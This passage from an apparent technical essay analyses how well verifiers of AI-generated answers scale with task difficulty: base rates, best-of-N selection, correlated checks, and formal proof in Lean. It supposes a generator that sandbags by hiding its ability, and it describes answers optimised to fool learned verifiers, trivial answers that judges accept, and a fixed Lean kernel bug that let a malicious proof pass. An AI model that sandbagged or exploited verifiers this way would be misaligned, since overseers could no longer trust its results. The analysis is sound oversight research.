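|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (for example, a person whose skill stays the same) | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1.4 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | No limit |

A verifier can keep pace by this standard and still become less useful. Suppose ω = 0.5, ρ1 = 1, and ε1 = γ = 0. As b and θ rise from 0 to 4, the TNR rises from 82% to 97%, but the TPR falls from 82% to 38%. D stays at 3, and raising λ by 2 would restore both rates to 82%. However, detecting the change before making this adjustment requires knowing the correct answers to hard items.

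### When right answers are rare

Most of the answers a verifier accepts can be wrong even if its acceptance is evidence that an answer is correct. For example, if a verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and the generator's accuracy falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and then 0.01, precision falls from 0.90 to 0.50 and then 0.08, even though the verifier itself has not changed.

Google DeepMind met this problem in December 2025, when it ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent, on 700 questions listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that the agent's own verifier passed 212 of the answers. Of the 200 that people could mark as right or wrong, 63 (31.5%) were technically correct. Only 13 (6.5%) also answered the question Erdős meant, and eight of those 13 questions already had solutions in the literature.

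The published counts cover only answers that passed, so they can't determine the TPR, but they do narrow down the FPR. Counting each problem as one answer and excluding the 12 ambiguous ones gives an FPR of about 22% if the verifier accepted every technically correct answer, and about 24% if it accepted only half. With a TPR of 90%, the same verifier would have had a precision of about 80% on a set where half the answers were right.

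*From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that records of AI work on Erdős problems are not exchangeable trials, because the results were checked in different ways. These records would therefore be a poor basis for estimating θ or b.

Base rates also matter when developers train a model on answers that a verifier has accepted. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to show that the share of false positives among accepted answers grows as the generator's ability on a problem falls. Suppose a generator has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each of 20 attempts, and the verifier has the rates above. The verifier has a 90% chance of accepting at least one answer, but each accepted answer has only an 8% chance of being right. The hardest problems would then add mostly wrong examples to the training data.

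Errors accumulate further when later work builds on accepted results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* warns that false lemmas pile up when a system generates many lemmas and the verifier is weak. If each accepted lemma independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten lemmas used in an argument are true is about 35%. If each lemma has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true rises to about 90%.

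### More attempts and more judges

Generating more answers makes it likelier that one of them is right, but the verifier limits how much this helps. Iyengar derives an exact formula for a system that draws N answers and submits a random one of those the verifier accepts. If it accepts none, the attempt counts as a failure. With s as the chance that the verifier accepts any one answer,

P(success) = precision × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

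The second factor is the chance that at least one answer passes. It approaches 1 as N grows, so success approaches the precision and can't exceed it. For a generator that is right 10% of the time and the verifier above, precision is 50% and s is 0.18:

| Answers drawn | At least one is right | System submits a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 34% | 27% |
| 16 | 81% | 48% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

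Iyengar shows a similar gap in real data. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually produced a right answer to 98% of them, but the accuracy of its most common answer stayed near 43%.

How lenient a verifier should be depends on how many attempts the generator gets. Iyengar examined an AI verifier that checked a coding agent's proposed software fixes. When the agent had one attempt per problem, applying a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct fixes and the agent could not try again. Using no verifier worked best with one attempt, a lenient threshold worked best with two, and a stricter threshold worked best with four or more.

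In the formula, a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, so extra attempts never hurt. Stroebl and colleagues penalize wrong answers and find that at most three attempts are worthwhile for Llama 3.1 8B on a programming benchmark, even if computation is free, because more attempts raise the risk of submitting a wrong program.

One could instead take a majority vote of several judges on each answer, which would help if their verdicts were independent. Under the joint model, at b = θ = 2 in the running example, the TPR and TNR are both 62%, and a majority of nine independent verdicts would raise them to 78%. But real judges tend to accept the same wrong answers, and a majority vote then reinforces their mistake. Iyengar proves that extra calls lower the precision ceiling exactly when they multiply the FPR by more than they multiply the TPR.

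| Change from one judge call to a majority of nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| FPR multiplied by | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| TPR multiplied by | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Share of tasks where the precision ceiling falls or rises | Falls on 61% | Rises on 86% |

On MATH-500 the harm was slight. Success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, so the extra calls mostly wasted money.

### Chains of checks with shared blind spots

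A stricter policy is to accept an answer only if it passes several checks. If each check accepts 30% of wrong answers, five independent checks would together accept 0.24%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses the case where the verifier is more likely to accept some wrong answers than others. Let α be the chance that a check accepts a particular wrong answer. The share of wrong answers that pass k checks is the average of α^k, which is larger than the kth power of the average α. The wrong answers that remain are those the verifier is most likely to accept, so each further check removes a smaller share of them.

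In Han's example, half the answers are right, every check accepts all the right ones, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3:

| Checks | Precision if checks are independent | Precision with the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After ten checks, the true failure rate is about 3,000 times what it would be if the checks were independent. Precision also has a ceiling if no check can catch some share z of the wrong answers. At that ceiling, the odds that an accepted answer is right equal the generator's odds of being right divided by z. With z = 10%, the ceiling is 91% for a generator that is right half the time and 53% for one that is right 10% of the time.

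When checks also reject some right answers, adding more checks can eventually lower precision. In Han's example, a check accepts on average 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Precision rises to 78.7% after five checks but falls to 62.3% after twenty. Very few of the right answers are almost certain to pass every check, but more of the wrong ones are, so wrong answers eventually make up most of what passes a long chain of checks.

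To represent this, the joint model would need a separate detection difficulty for each wrong answer, or at least an estimate of how much that difficulty varies. Han shows that two verdicts on each wrong answer are enough to estimate the correlation. The ceiling is much harder to measure. Han simulated one case where the verifier always accepted 10% of the wrong answers and another where it accepted those same answers 97% of the time. The ceilings are 91% and 100%, but Han could hardly tell the cases apart with five verdicts per answer, though fifty were enough.

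Han tested the method only on simulated data, but the practical advice seems sound because it follows from the shared errors that Iyengar and others measured. After the first few checks, a verifier from another model family or a different kind of evidence should help more than calling the same verifier again.

### Where extrapolation can fail

All these conditions assume that slopes fitted on tasks people can mark still hold on tasks they can't. This assumption is weakest for an item that no system has solved, because its b has no finite estimate and there are no right answers from which to estimate r. A small error in a slope also causes a larger error in r the further an item is from the middle of the fitted range. If ρ1 is wrong by 0.1, r will be wrong by 0.5 on an item five logits beyond the middle.

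Researchers can test for this by hiding the hardest items they can mark, fitting the model to the rest, and forecasting the TPR and TNR on the hidden items. They would need to repeat the test for each kind of verifier, because *Checking the Checkers* reports that general-purpose language models lose much more accuracy on hard items than the best verification systems do.

The same test should also be run using older models to predict newer ones, because *CurveShift* found that newer models can be better at hard problems than their general ability implies. Iyengar used the oldest of 175 coding systems to forecast how many problems later ones would solve. When the sample of old systems was small, every method's forecast was far too low, so the systems used for calibration need to resemble the ones that will be deployed. Stronger generators also get more wrong answers past fixed tests, so Iyengar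 recommends remeasuring the verifier's error rates whenever the generator changes.

A second danger is that the curves change shape. In the joint model, the TPR declines smoothly as b rises, but *VerifierBench* found that between 88% and 96% of wrongful rejections came from checking programs that rejected every piece of work on their task, valid or not. An average TPR of 40% might therefore mean that 40% of valid work passes on every task, or that all of it passes on two tasks in five and none on the others. A rejected generator has some chance of passing on another try in the first case, but usually not in the second. The problem lies in ρ1, and it would show in the distribution of TPRs across tasks but not in their average.

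The keeping-pace condition assumes that a more able verifier gains as much on hard items as on easy ones, but Zhou and colleagues found that better solvers were hardly better verifiers on hard problems. If the discrimination *a* in the verdict equations drops from 1 to 0.25 on hard items, the condition becomes 2*a*ω ≥ ρ1 + ε1 + γ. In the running example, φ would then have to rise by 2 for each unit of θ, four times as fast as before. Testing weak and strong verifiers on the same hard answers would show whether *a* falls on hard items.

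Generators may also start making different kinds of error. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of calculation mistakes and 20% of misread questions. If the share of errors that are misreadings rises from 20% to 80%, the TNR falls from 76% to 34%, even though the verifier detects each kind as well as before. An analyst would see a large γ and forecast a further decline with every gain in ability. The mistake is to give each item a single e, and it would show up if experts recorded the type of each error.

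In the Erdős study, 50 of the 63 technically correct answers solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one.

### Generators that exploit the verifier

The value of e changes when answers are optimised against the verifier. Picking the answer that a verifier rates highest favours answers it overrates, even without any intent to deceive. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) measured this on short programs, where running a program shows how good it really is. It compared the program that a learned verifier rated highest out of N with the best of the N, found by running them all. With few candidates, a weak verifier and a stronger one each achieved 94% of the best program's quality, but with 4,096 candidates this fell to 32% for the weak verifier and 59% for the stronger one.

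They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write real programs and language models judge them. With Haiku 4.5 also as the judge, the share fell from 84% with two candidates to 73% with 32. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, it fell from 86% to 82%, a drop that was not statistically significant. So a better verifier does seem to resist this pressure, at least on fairly easy programming tasks.

Training optimizes harder against a verifier than selection does. When Reddy M and Karmakar trained a generator against a fixed reward model, its score from the reward model rose while its performance on tests fell by 90%. When they refitted the reward model on a 10% stream of actual test results, test performance was six times as high as with the fixed model.

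Some verifiers accept answers with almost no content. *Checking the Checkers* reports that answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false positive rate to 81% for Llama-3-70B and 15% for GPT-4o.

Testing the verifier on random answers won't reveal this failure, because optimised answers are unusual. The obvious remedy is to mark a sample of the answers the verifier accepts in use. In one of the artificial tasks, 300 labels on programs the verifier had selected improved the verifier more than 3,000 labels on random programs did. The advantage did not carry over to real code. Reddy M and Karmakar think the verifier was too weak there for its selections to be informative.

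A generator that hides its ability distorts the estimate of θ instead. Suppose a generator working on items at b = 2 appears to have θ = 2 but really has θ = 4. In the running example, the overseer would calculate D = 1, but the true value is zero and acceptance carries no information. Checks for sandbagging may miss this if the system has underperformed evenly from the start. Its deliberate test mistakes could also be cruder than its real ones, making the verifier's TNR look better than it is. Marking accepted answers from real use would again provide the most direct evidence.

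### Tasks with decisive checks

On some tasks, checking an answer barely gets harder as finding one gets harder. The clearest example is a proof written in a formal language, which a program such as Lean can check step by step. A harder theorem may need a longer proof, but the check stays just as reliable. In the joint model, ρ1, ε1 and γ are all near zero for such tasks, so b* has no practical limit. Base rates also matter much less. If 1% of submitted proofs are valid and the checker accepts one invalid proof in 100,000, precision is still 99.9%.

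*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a benchmark built on this property. AI systems had to prove or disprove 68 previously unresolved conjectures in Lean, with a budget of $300 per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% and four other systems resolved none. An accepted proof was decisive even though there was no answer key and success was rare. This is a strong counterexample to any general claim that oversight by checking must fail on tasks beyond the overseer's ability.

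It is less clear how far the example extends. Two earlier benchmarks used open problems whose solution is an object that a computer can easily test, such as a graph. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems have no such object. Formal proof covers many more of them and gives the overseer an r near zero, but it raises b by making the generator's task harder. A system may find a correct argument and fail to formalise it, perhaps because Lean's mathematical library lacks a standard result that the argument uses.

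The checker can also have bugs. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* describes one, since fixed, that let a malicious program trick Lean's kernel, its core checker, into accepting a proof of any statement. The attack worked even through Comparator, the tool Adamczewski and Bloom used to guard against cheating. An independent checker called nanoda did not share the bug, but a single proof could exploit both that bug and a separate one in nanoda. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues from such cases, including an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted, that machine checking only moves the problem of trust into complicated software. This seems too pessimistic about honest mistakes, which are unlikely to resemble an attack on the kernel. The worry is more serious when the generator has been trained to get proofs accepted.

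The larger gap is between the formal statement and the question people meant to ask. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) notes that no tool checks whether the two match, and that an AI system that revises its translation until Lean accepts it may end up proving something else. Even careful transcription may not help if the source is flawed. For one Erdős problem, Feng and colleagues found that the database matched a paper by Erdős exactly, but that his wording in the paper was flawed.

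Checking statements is at least a smaller job than checking proofs. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, El Louadi (2026) measured the Lean files for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes, while the statements that experts had to read came to 55.6 kilobytes, 379 times less. But those statements contained 218 specially written definitions, and four weeks after the release, experts were still disputing whether one of them meant what OpenAI said it did.

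The base-rate problem returns when formal statements don't match the intended question. Suppose 5% of formal statements are wrong in a way that makes them easy to prove, and an AI system proves 80% of those. If it also proves 80% of the correct statements, 95% of its accepted proofs will answer the intended question. If the correct statements are so hard that it proves only 1% of them, that share drops to 19%. An auditor who catches 90% of the wrong statements and passes 95% of the correct ones would raise the share to 69%.

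Adamczewski and Bloom reduced this risk by fixing the statements in advance and having Bloom review each machine-written one. This care matters when successes are rare. GPT-6 Astra's 3% amounts to two conjectures, so one misstated conjecture that was easy to solve would have made up a third of its apparent successes.
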